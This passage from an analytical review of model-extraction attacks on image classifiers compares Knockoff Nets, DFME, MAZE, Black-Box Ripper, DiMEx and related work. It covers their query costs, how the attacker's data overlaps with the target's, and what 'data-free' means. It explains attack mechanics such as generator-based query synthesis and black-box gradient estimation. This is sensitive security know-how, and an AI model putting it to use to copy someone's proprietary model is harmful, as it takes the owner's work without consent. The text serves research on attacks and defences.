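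ML-Doctor and *Beyond Labeling Oracles* show that an attacker doesn't need the training records themselves to make a good copy. In ML-Doctor, new images from the same distribution gave higher fidelity than training records in every comparison in the table. The attacker's data still matters, since a substitute model trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10 fell 16 points short of the target. Neither paper shows how accuracy changes when an attacker replaces training records with the same number of fresh samples. The evidence on that comes from the distillation experiment on CIFAR-100, and results for a wider range of targets would be useful.

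### What the labels would cost

An attack that saves only the cost of labels is worthwhile only if its queries cost less than the labels would. Shafran and colleagues compare these costs for CIFAR-10, using one attack that needs 20 million queries and another that needs 3,000. The first is a data-free attack, which queries the target with images from a generator. The 3,000 queries in the second are 5% of all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, including the 10,000 test images; 5% of the training set alone would be 2,500.

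Their text refers to Google's price for labelling the collection, $2,000, but the calculation uses Amazon's, which is $2,400. The highest price per query at which an attack still costs no more than the labels is

break-even price = labelling cost / number of queries

| Labelling price | 20 million queries | 3,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, $2,400 | $0.00012 | $0.80 |
| Google, $2,000 | $0.00010 | $0.67 |

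The choice of company hardly matters, since the data-free attack needs more than 6,000 times as many queries as the small attack. If a service charged a tenth of a cent per query, the data-free attack would cost $20,000 and the small attack $3.

The comparison slightly favors the small attack, however. An attacker who has 3,000 photographs could also pay people to label just those. At Amazon's price of 4 cents each, that would cost $120, so the attack saves money only if a query costs less than 4 cents, not 80. The resulting substitute would also be worse than one trained on all of CIFAR-10.

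The calculation also undervalues the data-free attack because it counts only labels. Anyone can download CIFAR-10, but the scans behind a medical classifier may be impossible to buy, and an attacker without them might find $20,000 cheap. Whether the target is worth more than its labels therefore depends on how hard the data is to get, which a benchmark of public photographs can't measure.

### Attacks that aim at fidelity

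Shafran and colleagues do not study fidelity, so their claim about labels concerns accuracy, and it makes sense for an attacker who wants an accurate model. Jagielski and colleagues had already observed in 2019 that a thief naturally has data to send to the target, because the thief wants a model that can label such data without querying the target.

An attacker who wants fidelity can't get it from true labels. A substitute that is always right agrees with the target exactly where the target is right, so

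fidelity of a perfect classifier = accuracy of the target

A perfect classifier would have a fidelity of 83.64% against the MNLI target and 51.7% against the SimpleCNN target on STL10. In ML-Doctor, the attacker with shadow images reached 66.3% on STL10, so the substitute must have shared some of the target's mistakes. It could have made some of them without copying, since two weak classifiers may well mislabel the same images in the same way. Training a substitute on the true labels of the same images would show how many mistakes it shares with the target without copying.

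*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measures how much more often a distilled model agrees with its teacher than a model trained on the labels of the same amount of data does, and relates this to the performance gain from distillation. On reduced datasets, the extra agreement and the performance gain rose together across several sizes and collections. This suggests that a target's answers can be more useful than labels to an attacker who has few examples, even one who only wants accuracy. However, the result is a correlation, and the researchers controlled both the teacher and the distilled model, which shared the same design.

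Agreement in those experiments never reached 100%, and having the entire training set doesn't guarantee that it will. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study, apparently the 2019 experiment with pictures of clothing, in which the copy reached at most 93.4% agreement even though the attacker had all the training data and the training settings. Training usually starts with random parameters and goes through the records in a random order, so even the owner would get a somewhat different model by training again.

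Attacks that recover a model's weights avoid this problem because they don't train anything. Jagielski and colleagues report that their attack on two-layer networks produced copies that agreed with the target on 100% of the test samples. The attacker needed the target's outputs at very high numerical precision, so true labels would have been useless, as would a service that returned only labels.

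This approach also has limits. Jagielski and colleagues prove that copying some two-layer networks of width 3k takes on the order of pᵏ queries, where p is the number of values each input feature can take. Such a network can return zero almost everywhere and something else in one tiny region, which the attacker has to find. For images with 256 brightness levels per pixel, copying a network nine units wide (k = 3) takes about 17 million queries. The proof concerns networks built to be difficult, and it assumes that the attacker learns about the target only from its answers.

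## Knockoff Nets and the overlap between supposedly unrelated images

An attacker who has neither the training records nor fresh samples can still query the target model with pictures of other things. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) tested how well this works. Its attacker doesn't know the target's architecture, its training images or even what its classes mean. For example, a service might return 200 probabilities for each picture without revealing that they stand for 200 species of bird.

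Knockoff Nets uses P_V for the distribution of the target's images (V stands for "victim") and P_A for the distribution of the attacker's. The queries come from P_A but the test images come from P_V, so the substitute has to classify images from a distribution it may not have been trained on. The notation allows P_A and P_V to differ but does not measure by how much.

### Four targets and four sources of queries

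The four targets classified 256 kinds of object (Caltech256), 200 bird species (CUBS200), 67 kinds of indoor scene (Indoor67) and five grades of an eye disease from pictures of the retina (Diabetic5). As a reference point, Orekondy and colleagues queried each target with its own training images. They also used 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, and 550,000 photographs in 600 categories from OpenImages, which was collected from Flickr. The last source, D², pooled 2.2 million images, including general collections and the training images of all four targets.

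The table shows the accuracy of the substitutes when the attacker chose images at random. The last three rows are for 60,000 queries.

| Attacker's images | Caltech256 | CUBS200 | Indoor67 | Diabetic5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Target model, for comparison) | 78.8% | 76.5% | 74.9% | 58.1% |
| Target's training images | 82.6% | 70.3% | 74.4% | 54.3% |
| D² | 76.6% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 48.9% |
| ImageNet | 75.4% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 47.7% |
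| OpenImages | 73.6% | 65.6% | 69.9% | 47.0% |

With ImageNet or OpenImages, the substitutes reached 81 to 96% of the target's accuracy. To see how unrelated these collections were, the researchers calculated

class overlap = 100 × |K ∩ Z| / |K|

where K is the set of the target's classes and Z is the set of classes in the attacker's collection.

| Attacker's images | Caltech256 | CUBS200 | Indoor67 | Diabetic5 |
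|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 42% | 1% | 15% | 0% |
| OpenImages | 44% | 0.5% | 6% | 0% |

Knockoff Nets describes this overlap as purely coincidental. The overlap doesn't predict the results very well. The Indoor67 substitute did better with OpenImages than with ImageNet, although OpenImages covered fewer of the target's classes. The bird substitute was 68.0% accurate even though, by this count, ImageNet covered only two of the 200 species.

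D² contained all of the target's training images but beat ImageNet by only 0.3 to 1.8 points, probably because the attacker sent very few of those images to the target. A random sample of 60,000 images is less than 3% of the pool, so on average it would include only about 160 of the 6,000 bird pictures used for training. An attacker's pool can therefore contain far more of the training data than its queries do.

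In the paper's adaptive strategy, the attacker finds useful pictures by sorting the images by label and learning from the target's answers which labels to use more often. With D², this attacker reached 68.3% accuracy on the bird target after 10,000 queries instead of 60,000. With ImageNet, the attacker began with a general collection and no idea of the task, but ended up choosing mostly birds and other animals, many of them relevant to the target, and accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.7%. The strategy requires labels for the attacker's images, which the random attacker doesn't need. On the retina target, it reduced accuracy with ImageNet from 47.7% to 44.6%.

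When Orekondy and colleagues attacked a real company's face-analysis service, they queried it with problem-domain data instead of unrelated images. The service returned predictions only for faces, so most other photographs would have wasted the attacker's money. The queries came from one of two collections, either 220,000 celebrity portraits or 98,000 faces cropped from OpenImages. The 2018 preprint reports that the substitute models reached 76 to 82% of the service's accuracy for about $30 in fees.

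### The attack under other assumptions

In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) repeated the attack with 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each class. They added two targets, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs in 43 classes. The substitutes reached 97% of their targets' accuracy on Caltech256, 91% on birds, 75% on retinas, 97% on traffic signs and 93% on CIFAR-10. The attack worked again, although less well on retinas than in the original experiment.

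In the original experiments, both the target and the substitute started from a network already trained on ImageNet. Atli and colleagues then replaced two of their targets with smaller networks trained from scratch.

| Task | How the target was trained | Target's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Pre-trained on ImageNet | 98.1% | 94.8% |
| Traffic signs | From scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% |
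| CIFAR-10 | Pre-trained on ImageNet | 94.6% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | From scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% |

Both the target and the substitute were pre-trained on ImageNet, which was also the source of the attacker's queries. This matters for the claim that the attacker's images were unrelated, even though ImageNet photographs may have little to do with traffic signs.

A difference in architecture can't explain the whole drop. When the attacker used a different pre-trained architecture against the pre-trained targets, the substitutes were still 90.1% accurate on traffic signs and 82.9% on CIFAR-10. Shared pre-training therefore probably explains much of the original success, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect because the new targets were also smaller and less accurate.

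The researchers also tested a service that returns only labels. Accuracy fell from 68.5% to 41.9% on Caltech256 and from 54.8% to 18.0% on birds, but only from 92.4% to 91.6% on traffic signs. They attribute the difference to the number of classes, since a single label leaves out more information when there are 200 classes than when there are five. They count CIFAR-10 among the targets with little or no loss, but they report a drop from 71.1% to 53.6%. The starting accuracies are lower than in their first experiment (54.8% instead of 70.9% for birds, for example), so these results are comparable only with each other.

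In another test, the attacker queried the other four pre-trained targets with retina images. The substitutes were between 3.9% and 41.9% accurate, so not just any images will work. Retina images all look much alike, however, so their lack of variety may have hurt accuracy as much as their unfamiliar subject. This result is compatible with the earlier conclusion by Orekondy and colleagues that any large and diverse set of images makes a good source of queries.

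Finally, Atli and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows the task and collects pictures to match is more realistic and would do better, but they don't run this attack. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) nevertheless lists their attack as requiring knowledge of the training distribution, and Knockoff Nets as requiring no prior knowledge. Oliynyk and colleagues put both papers under non-problem-domain data, which fits the experiments better.

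### Why ImageNet is hard to call unrelated

ImageNet's thousand classes include animals, vehicles, tools and furniture, so it will overlap with nearly any task that involves everyday photographs. The amount of overlap depends on how one counts. Atli and colleagues first state that CIFAR-10 has no labels in common with ImageNet, and later that the two share "families of classes". Both statements can be true because CIFAR-10 has one class called "dog", while ImageNet has more than a hundred classes for different breeds. The label names don't match, but an attacker who uses ImageNet still has thousands of pictures of dogs.

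The 1% overlap for birds probably has the same weakness. ImageNet and CUBS200 both have classes for the indigo bunting and the red-breasted merganser. ImageNet also has classes for the goldfinch and the junco, while CUBS200 has the American goldfinch and the dark-eyed junco. That makes at least four related classes, or 2%, before counting any of ImageNet's other birds. Even traffic signs, which Atli and colleagues list as having no overlap, are close to ImageNet's class for street signs.

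Overlap can also vary by class, which a single figure for the whole collection would hide. The pre-trained CIFAR-10 target was 96% accurate on horses and 95% on deer, while the substitute was 79% and 84% accurate. On each of the other eight classes, the substitute was 2 to 7 points less accurate than the target. The target had labelled relatively few of the ImageNet photographs as horses or deer, so the substitute had few examples of them.

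One can also measure the overlap by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart, instead of comparing names. Atli and colleagues did this as a defence, to detect attackers from their queries. On retinas and traffic signs, the detector caught 99% of the ImageNet queries and let through 99% of the genuine ones. On Caltech256 it caught 63% and let through 56%, which is not much better than chance. By this test, ImageNet photographs are clearly different from retina images but hard to distinguish from the images an ordinary Caltech256 customer would send.

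The test also has a weakness, because a detector may pick up differences unrelated to the images' subjects. For CIFAR-10, it was 96% accurate on both kinds of query, even though both sets of images include dogs. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and the researchers enlarged them to 224, so the detector might have recognized them by their blur alone.

Other defences rely on the same difference between thieves and customers. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Isolation and Induction*, train the target to give uninformative answers to images outside its distribution. Like Orekondy and colleagues, they use separate symbols for the target's distribution and the attacker's. They accept that theft is generally inevitable if the two distributions are close enough and the query budget is large enough, since the model has to answer honest customers properly. An owner who tests such a defence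 only with very different images may therefore overestimate its protection.

### Shared pictures, classes and features

These cases involve three kinds of overlap, which a report on an attack should keep apart:

- **Records.** The same picture is in the attacker's collection and the target's training set. D² was built this way on purpose.
- **Classes.** Both collections show the same kind of thing in different pictures. Caltech256 and OpenImages both contain ladders, for example, and the adaptive attacker learned to take ladders from OpenImages.
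- **Visual features.** The collections have no class in common, but their pictures contain similar shapes, colours or textures. A photograph of a red ball has a round red edge, and so do many traffic signs.

One kind of overlap can occur without the others. If a training set contains a photograph labeled "dog", and another collection contains the same photograph with the dog cropped out and the label "sofa", the two collections share part of a record but not a class. Images in the same class can also have different features, since a pencil sketch of a ladder looks little like a photograph of one.

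They may also affect the copy differently. The experiments with training records suggested that a target gives less revealing answers to training images it has memorised. For an attacker who wants fidelity, a new picture of a ladder might therefore be more useful than one from the training set. Shared features help more generally, by supplying edges and textures from which the substitute can build the classes it needs. Nobody can remove this kind of overlap completely, because almost all photographs share some features.

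### Removing the overlap or reporting it

Researchers either delete known overlap to match the stated assumption, or keep it and report its size because a real attacker's images might overlap too. If an attack still works after the deletion, that supports the claim that an attacker needs no pictures of the target's classes. But an attacker who doesn't know the task couldn't identify the shared classes to remove them, so deleting them can make the attack look weaker than it is.

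Orekondy and colleagues kept the overlap and reported it, as did Atli and colleagues in their attacks. For some of their detectors, Atli and colleagues instead removed the classes that the target's data shared with ImageNet. This made little difference for the bird data, as expected when only 1% of the classes were removed. One detector caught 95% of the attacker's queries, up from 94%.

The 42% overlap for Caltech256 is the share of the target's classes that ImageNet covers, or about 108 of 256. If each matches one ImageNet class, the overlap is only about 11% of the attacker's 1,000 classes. Oliynyk and colleagues classify data as non-problem-domain when more than half of the attacker's samples are unrelated, so ImageNet would easily qualify.

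Doing both would be better than either and needn't require more queries, because the researcher already has the target's answers after the attack and can use them to train a second substitute without the shared classes. A third substitute, trained after deleting the same number of unrelated images instead, would show how much of any drop in performance comes from having less data. The difference in performance between the second and third substitutes would measure what the shared classes contributed.

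### Is a second medical collection unrelated?

Specialised images raise the opposite problem, because two collections can share a field but no classes. Suppose the target is trained on PathMNIST, small pictures of stained colon tissue in nine classes. One attacker has TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes of everyday things. Another has TissueMNIST, greyscale images of kidney cells. Neither contains the target's tissue types, so the class overlap is 0% for both.

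Most people would still say that the kidney cells in TissueMNIST are closer to the target's data than the images in TinyImageNet are. TissueMNIST is problem-domain data if "context" means medical microscopy, but it is as far outside the task as TinyImageNet if "context" means telling types of colon tissue apart. The narrower reading seems preferable, because the attacker's data should be on the same task as the target's, and "medical" covers pictures as different as X-rays and skin photographs. But readers then couldn't tell from the label that one attacker had access to microscope images, so a paper should name the attacker's dataset and describe what it has in common with the target's.

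A shared field does not guarantee a better copy. In the 2019 Knockoff Nets results, ImageNet had no classes in common with the retina target, yet a substitute trained on the target's answers to ImageNet images was 47.7% accurate, compared with 54.3% for one trained on its answers to its own training images. Guessing would have scored 20%. Everyday photographs were thus fairly useful for copying a retina classifier, while retina images were poor queries for copying classifiers of everyday things. A distance measure that is the same in both directions would miss this difference, because a collection's usefulness depends on its variety as well as its resemblance to the target's data.

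## Attacks called data-free

Some attacks called data-free use a generator that was never trained on real photographs, as the strict sense of the term requires. Others use a generator that was, so they are data-free only in the loose sense.

### How DFME makes its own queries

Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, developed an attack of the strict kind, called DFME. It repeats four steps until the query budget runs out:

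1. The generator, a small network with random starting parameters, turns a list of random numbers into an image.
2. The attacker sends the image to the target and runs the same image through the substitute.
3. The attacker adjusts the generator so that its next images make the two models disagree more.
4. The attacker generates further images, queries the target with them and adjusts the substitute so that the two models disagree less.

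In the experiments, the attacker updated the substitute five times for each update of the generator. Once the substitute matches the target on one kind of image, that kind no longer produces disagreement, and training pushes the generator towards others. The objective is

min over S, max over G of E_z [ L( V(G(z)), S(G(z)) ) ]

Here z is the list of random numbers, G(z) is the generated image, V is the target, S is the substitute and E_z is the average over many lists. L measures disagreement as the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' raw scores, Σ |vᵢ − sᵢ|. If a service returns only probabilities, the attacker can approximate the raw scores by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the mean of these logarithms.

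To adjust the generator, the attacker has to know how the disagreement would change if the pixels changed. The substitute's share of this is easy to calculate, but the target's parameters are hidden. The attacker therefore nudges the image slightly, queries the target again and estimates the gradient from the difference:

gradient ≈ (1/m) · Σ d · [ L(x + ε·uⱼ) − L(x) ] / ε · uⱼ

In this formula, x is the image, uⱼ is a random direction, m is the number of directions tried and ε is the size of the nudge, which was 0.001. The number of pixel values, d, is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture, and it compensates for the small part of the full gradient that a single random direction picks up. If a nudge raises the disagreement from 0.300 to 0.302, the rate of change is 0.002/0.001 = 2, and the attacker trains the generator to move further in that direction, or in the opposite direction if the disagreement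 falls.

Estimating the gradient along one direction per image was enough. The substitute reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 10 million queries with one direction and 20 million with ten. The estimate can be very rough, but its sign has to be correct. When Truong and colleagues flipped the sign at random half of the time, accuracy never rose above 20%. With one direction, 71% of the queries are used to train the substitute and the rest to estimate gradients.

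On CIFAR-10, the substitute was 88.1% accurate after 20 million queries, compared with 95.5% for the target. Ten million more queries raised this to 89.9%. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the substitute reached 95.2% after 2 million queries, compared with 96.2% for the target. The researchers saw no resemblance between the generated images and the CIFAR-10 photographs.

The attack depends on detailed probabilities instead of data. Changing an image by 0.001 barely alters it, so a service that rounded its probabilities to two decimals would often return the same numbers before and after the change. The logarithm of a probability rounded to 0.00 would also be undefined.

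### How similar do real images have to be?

Truong and colleagues also measured the substitute's accuracy when the attacker used real images instead of a generator, with a limit of 50,000 different images.

| Attacker's images | CIFAR-10 target (95.5%) | SVHN target (96.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | not tested |
| SVHN | 66.6% | 96.3% |
| SVHN, only five of the ten digits | not tested | 96.1% |
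| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

They conclude that similar images are critical for copying a model with a complex task, and that simple tasks are easier to steal. The CIFAR-10 column supports this, but the SVHN column is harder to explain by similarity. The SVHN target classifies house numbers, so MNIST's digits are problem-domain data for it, while CIFAR-10's photographs of frogs and lorries are non-problem-domain data. Yet CIFAR-10 gave the better copy, by 6.5 points. CIFAR-10 images were excellent queries for the SVHN target, but SVHN images were poor queries for the CIFAR-10 target. Similarly, everyday photographs had helped to copy a retina classifier, but retina images had not helped to copy a classifier of everyday photographs.

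CIFAR-100 did so well partly because it and CIFAR-10 are both subsets of a larger collection, TinyImages. Removing the shared classes from CIFAR-100 would still leave pictures from the same source, with the same size and kind of blur. Several attacks called data-free train their generators on this material.

To describe such differences, Truong and colleagues use four properties of a dataset:

D = { 𝒳, P(X), 𝒴, P(Y|X) }

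The first two properties are the possible inputs and how likely each one is, as in the definition of a domain that Oliynyk and colleagues borrowed in 2023. The other two are the possible labels and how likely each label is for a given input. These two distinguish a lorry detector from a rain detector that uses the same traffic pictures. But an attacker's images usually have no labels, so the label properties describe the target's task better than they describe the attacker's data.

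The researchers also blended images from two collections pixel by pixel, x = (1 − λ)·x_t + λ·x_s, where x_t comes from CIFAR-10 and x_s from SVHN or MNIST. Accuracy fell as λ rose from 0 to 1. But a blended image belongs to neither collection, so λ measures how much the attacker has diluted the CIFAR-10 images rather than how different the two collections are.

An attacker with 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-100 got a more accurate copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier than DFME did using a generator and 400 times as many queries. An attack that uses no real data makes sense mainly when no public dataset resembles the target's training data, as with a classifier of rare medical scans. Truong and colleagues say they developed DFME because training data can be hard to acquire, but they tested it only on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

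### MAZE and the value of a hundred photographs

*MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) introduced a similar attack at about the same time. It measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities, and tries ten directions for each gradient estimate. It also retrains the substitute on stored answers, which requires no new queries and raised accuracy by 7.3% on average. After 30 million queries, the substitute was 89.85% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.26% for the target.

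This result is in some doubt. Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce MAZE from the published description and reached at most 45.6% accuracy, with 20 million queries and a different target. When they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence in their own attack, accuracy dropped from 88.1% to 76.7%. Attacks of this kind seem to depend heavily on details of the training.

A variant called MAZE-PD (for "partial data") gives the attacker 100 random images from the target's training set. Another network, the critic, learns to distinguish these from generated images, and the attacker trains the generator to produce images that both cause disagreement and score well with the critic. To reach 90% of the target's accuracy on CIFAR-10, MAZE needed 30 million queries and MAZE-PD needed 10 million. For traffic signs, the number fell from 30 million to 1.25 million.

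The hundred photographs were of little use without the generator. An older method that queries the target with altered copies of 100 such photographs produced a substitute only 25.1% accurate on CIFAR-10.

MAZE-PD is also an awkward case for the loose definition of "data-free". It meets the definition because the substitute learns only from generated images, but the attacker holds some of the target's own training images and uses them to train the critic that guides the generator. Kariyappa and colleagues don't call the attack data-free.

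### Generators trained on real photographs

*Black-Box Ripper* (Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues, 2020) trains its generator on photographs before sending any queries. The attacker then searches for inputs to the generator that produce useful images. For the class "frog", for example, the search starts with 30 random lists of numbers, which the generator turns into 30 images. The attacker keeps the ten images for which the target's output is closest to 100% "frog", replaces the other 20 with slightly altered copies of those ten, and repeats this for up to ten rounds. The attacker then adds the best image to the substitute's training data.

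One finished image can take 30 + 10 × 20 = 230 queries, even if the attacker never sends the same image twice. Bărbălău and colleagues aimed for accuracy regardless of the number of queries, and did not report the total.

For a CIFAR-10 target with 82.5% accuracy, the generator was trained on CIFAR-100, excluding the classes the two datasets share. The table compares this method with sending the CIFAR-100 photographs directly to the target, as in Knockoff Nets.

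| CIFAR-100 classes the attacker has | Photographs sent directly | Generator and search |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 74.5% | 79.0% |
| 40 | 65.7% | 76.5% |
| 10 | 46.6% | 77.9% |
| 6 | 36.4% | 69.9% |

The generator tended to help more when the attacker had fewer classes. The generator's training data could still include the target's domain, broadly defined. CIFAR-100 has far more than ten classes of animals and vehicles, so many must remain among the 90 classes. The smaller sets contain classes less similar to those in CIFAR-10.

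A second target classified ten species of monkey with 77.4% accuracy. The researchers attacked it using existing generators. One trained on celebrity portraits led to a substitute with 69.4% accuracy, and one trained on cats and dogs led to a substitute with 71.6%. Neither dataset was of monkeys, but the search found generated images that could stand in for them. One generated cat, surrounded by leaves and branches, scored 99.37% for "common squirrel monkey", a species that the training photographs often showed in trees.

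*Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) describes an attack on services that return only a label. DFME's gradient estimate would be nearly useless there, because a tiny change to the input seldom changes the label. The attack instead uses the substitute's gradients, on the assumption that the substitute comes to resemble the target.

Their attacker first trains a generator on a collection of "proxy" images, which may be unrelated to the task. The attacker then sends a mixture of generated and proxy images to the target and trains a temporary substitute on the answers. The attacker uses this substitute to adjust the generator so that its images spread evenly over the target's classes, while another network keeps them similar to the proxy images. Finally, the attacker trains a new substitute from scratch on generated images, alternating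 between improving it and improving the generator. The two preparatory rounds take 50,000 queries each and the last stage takes up to 8 million, for a total of up to 8.1 million.

If the proxy images are photographs, the attack sends real data to the target, although it trains the final substitute only on generated images. It is then data-free in the loose sense, but it would break a rule that forbids real data in the queries.

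An attack called data-free can also be data-free in the strict sense. In one version, Sanyal and colleagues replaced the photographs with 50,000 computer-drawn pictures of overlapping triangles, rectangles, circles and ellipses. Against a CIFAR-10 target with 95.6% accuracy, the copied model was 84.5% accurate. Real photographs of house numbers gave 84.8%, which is hardly better. Forty CIFAR-100 classes that exclude animals and vehicles, such as furniture, flowers and trees, gave 92.1%, though pictures of roads in those classes could well contain cars.

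For a CIFAR-100 target with 78.5% accuracy, the choice of images used to train the generator mattered much more. Drawn shapes gave 43.6% and CIFAR-10 photographs gave 72.8%. Strict and loose attacks can therefore differ by almost nothing or by 29 points, depending on which photographs trained the generator.

The paper uses the label inconsistently. In its abstract, "data-free" means that the attacker lacks the training dataset. One table lists Knockoff Nets among the attacks that need data. Another marks it as data-free, although its attacker sends real photographs to the target.

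### DiMEx and a public generator

An attacker can also download a generator that someone else trained. In *DiMEx*, Thesia and Suthar (2026) use Stable Diffusion v1.5 and leave its parameters unchanged. They argue that attacks such as DFME waste thousands of queries at the start, while the untrained generator still produces noise.

DiMEx looks for images on which the target's answer has high entropy, meaning that the probability is spread across classes. Stable Diffusion creates each image from 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. Because this space is so large, the attacker searches a much smaller one and uses a fixed random matrix to map each point into the larger space. To choose the next point, the attacker uses a statistical model based on the results so far. The attacker then adds small random changes to each point and queries the target with the resulting group of images.

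The threat model gives the attacker neither the training data nor any "in-distribution proxy data". This wording excludes only similar images, but the accompanying formula, D_proxy = ∅, means that the attacker has no proxy data of any kind. Thesia and Suthar don't say which images Stable Diffusion learned from. A general-purpose generator that can draw cats and lorries must have learned from pictures of them, so its training data very probably included images like those in CIFAR-10. The paper's sample queries suggest the same for SVHN, since they looked like digits from the first query onwards.

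Stable Diffusion normally generates images from a text prompt, but the paper doesn't mention one. An attacker would need to know the task to write a prompt such as "a house number".

Thesia and Suthar measure fidelity, the share of test images on which the substitute agrees with the target, rather than accuracy. With labels only, their CIFAR-10 substitute reached 41.5% after 2,000 queries, 68.9% after 10,000 and 83.1% after 100,000. They report 25.1%, 62.3% and 85.2% for DFME, so the public generator helped most at the beginning.

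These figures need independent checking. The entropy of a single label is always zero, so the search as described has no signal to follow when a service returns only labels, and the paper does not explain how the search worked in that setting. The DFME results are also surprisingly good. Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million queries and full probabilities to reach 85% accuracy. The targets and measures differ, but those differences hardly explain a hundredfold reduction in queries with less informative answers.

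The next table puts the CIFAR-10 results together. It isn't a ranking, because the targets differ and so does the detail of their answers.

| Source | What the generator learned from | Answers | Queries | Target's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | no images | probabilities | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| Kariyappa and colleagues | no images | probabilities | 30 million | 92.3% | 89.9% |
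| Sanyal and colleagues | drawn shapes | labels | up to 8.1 million | 95.6% | 84.5% |
| Sanyal and colleagues | 40 CIFAR-100 classes | labels | up to 8.1 million | 95.6% | 92.1% |
| Bărbălău and colleagues | 40 CIFAR-100 classes | probabilities | not reported | 82.5% | 76.5% |
| Thesia and Suthar | the data behind Stable Diffusion | labels | 100,000 | not reported | 83.1% (fidelity) |

### The case for each reading

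The strict reading of "data-free" is useful because it isolates what an attacker can learn from the target alone. Suppose a hospital keeps its scans secret and nothing similar is public. If an attack that uses drawn shapes can copy the hospital's classifier, keeping the scans secret doesn't protect the model. A successful attack that uses Stable Diffusion wouldn't show how much it relied on the classifier's answers and how much on medical pictures in the generator's training data.

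The loose reading, which allows a public generator, describes many real attackers better, because anyone can download one with less effort than collecting photographs. Forbidding public generators makes the experiment purer, but it assumes an attacker who ignores a freely available tool. The rule would also be hard to enforce, since a generator's developers may not publish a full list of its training data.

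Generators differ in how much they help an attacker, even though all are easy to use. The loose sense of "data-free" covers both a generator trained on house numbers, which helped no more than drawn shapes, and one trained with 100 of the target's own records, which saved 20 million queries. Naming the generator's training data therefore tells a reader more than calling the attack "data-free" in either sense.

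### What a strict attacker still has to know

Even DFME and MAZE assume some knowledge. The generator has to produce images of the size and type that the target accepts, such as 32 by 32 pixels in colour. The attacker also has to know how many classes there are, to give the substitute the right number of outputs. A service that returns a probability for every class reveals this number in its first answer, but if it returns only labels, the attacker may have to look the number up or guess. Any customer could probably learn these facts, and none of them is a real image, so the attacks can still be called data-free in the strict sense.

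Tuning is a more serious problem, because an attacker who knew nothing about the task couldn't tell how many queries were needed. DFME used 2 million for SVHN and 20 million for CIFAR-10. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their query counts leave out the queries used to choose the training settings, and that accuracy can be sensitive to those settings.

The drawn shapes raise the same question. Sanyal and colleagues compared several versions against a CIFAR-10 target. Large shapes led to a copy with 80.3% accuracy, small ones to one with 56.3%, and a mixture of both to one with 85.9%. They also preferred grey shapes to coloured ones because the first substitute was more accurate when trained on grey. The attack used no photographs, but measuring these accuracies takes real, labelled test images. Without such images, an attacker could see from the target's answers that the grey shapes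 were spread more evenly over the classes, but not that the mixture led to a more accurate copy than small shapes alone.

*Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) shows how much accuracy an attacker can lose by not having a test set. Whenever the generator changes, the substitute has to learn from a different kind of image, and its accuracy on real photographs can rise or fall sharply. With an earlier leading method, a CIFAR-10 substitute was 51.43% accurate after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. Picking the better version requires test images, so an attacker without any has to stop at an arbitrary point.

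Their attack, MetaDFME, tries to make the stopping point matter less. It assumes that the attacker has no public images, knows no statistics about the target's data and receives only labels. In each round, the attacker makes a temporary copy of the generator and trains it to produce images on which several substitutes disagree. The original generator then moves only part of the way towards the copy:

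θ_new = θ_old + ε · (θ_copy − θ_old)

Here θ is the generator's parameters and ε is the fraction of the distance it moves. This keeps features that remain useful from round to round, so the images change less abruptly. Nguyen and colleagues report much steadier accuracy and an improvement of up to 10.3% over the earlier method. They measured both on the target's test set. Their attacker doesn't have that test set, so it would get a more dependable copy but still couldn't tell how accurate the copy was.

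## One attack run with three kinds of data

The attacks described so far differ in their targets, query budgets and training methods, so it is hard to tell how much the attacker's data contributed to any one result. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk et al., March 2025) varies the data and keeps almost everything else the same. The same scores already appear in Oliynyk's 2023 diploma thesis, *Man of Steal*, so the experiments are about two years older than the paper.

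### The design and the main results

The researchers trained all three target models on the same 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. SimpleNet, a network with about 5 million parameters, was 91.76% accurate. ResNet-34, with about 21 million, was 93.61% accurate when trained from scratch and 97.14% accurate when pre-trained on ImageNet first. The targets returned only labels.

The attacker's substitute model was a SimpleNet trained from scratch, or a ResNet-18 or ResNet-34 pre-trained on ImageNet. The query budget was 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 45,000. For original data, the attacker had the target's own training photographs, which count as original even in the narrow sense. For problem-domain data, the attacker had CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes. The "data-free" attacker had images from Stable Diffusion 2.1.

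The table shows the results for ResNet-18 when the attacker chose queries at random. Each cell gives accuracy, then fidelity, on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs.

| Attacker's data | Queries | SimpleNet target | ResNet-34 target, from scratch | ResNet-34 target, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 82.2% / 81.3% | 82.3% / 82.5% | 82.6% / 82.7% |
| CINIC-10 | 1,000 | 68.6% / 68.8% | 71.3% / 71.5% | 73.2% / 73.4% |
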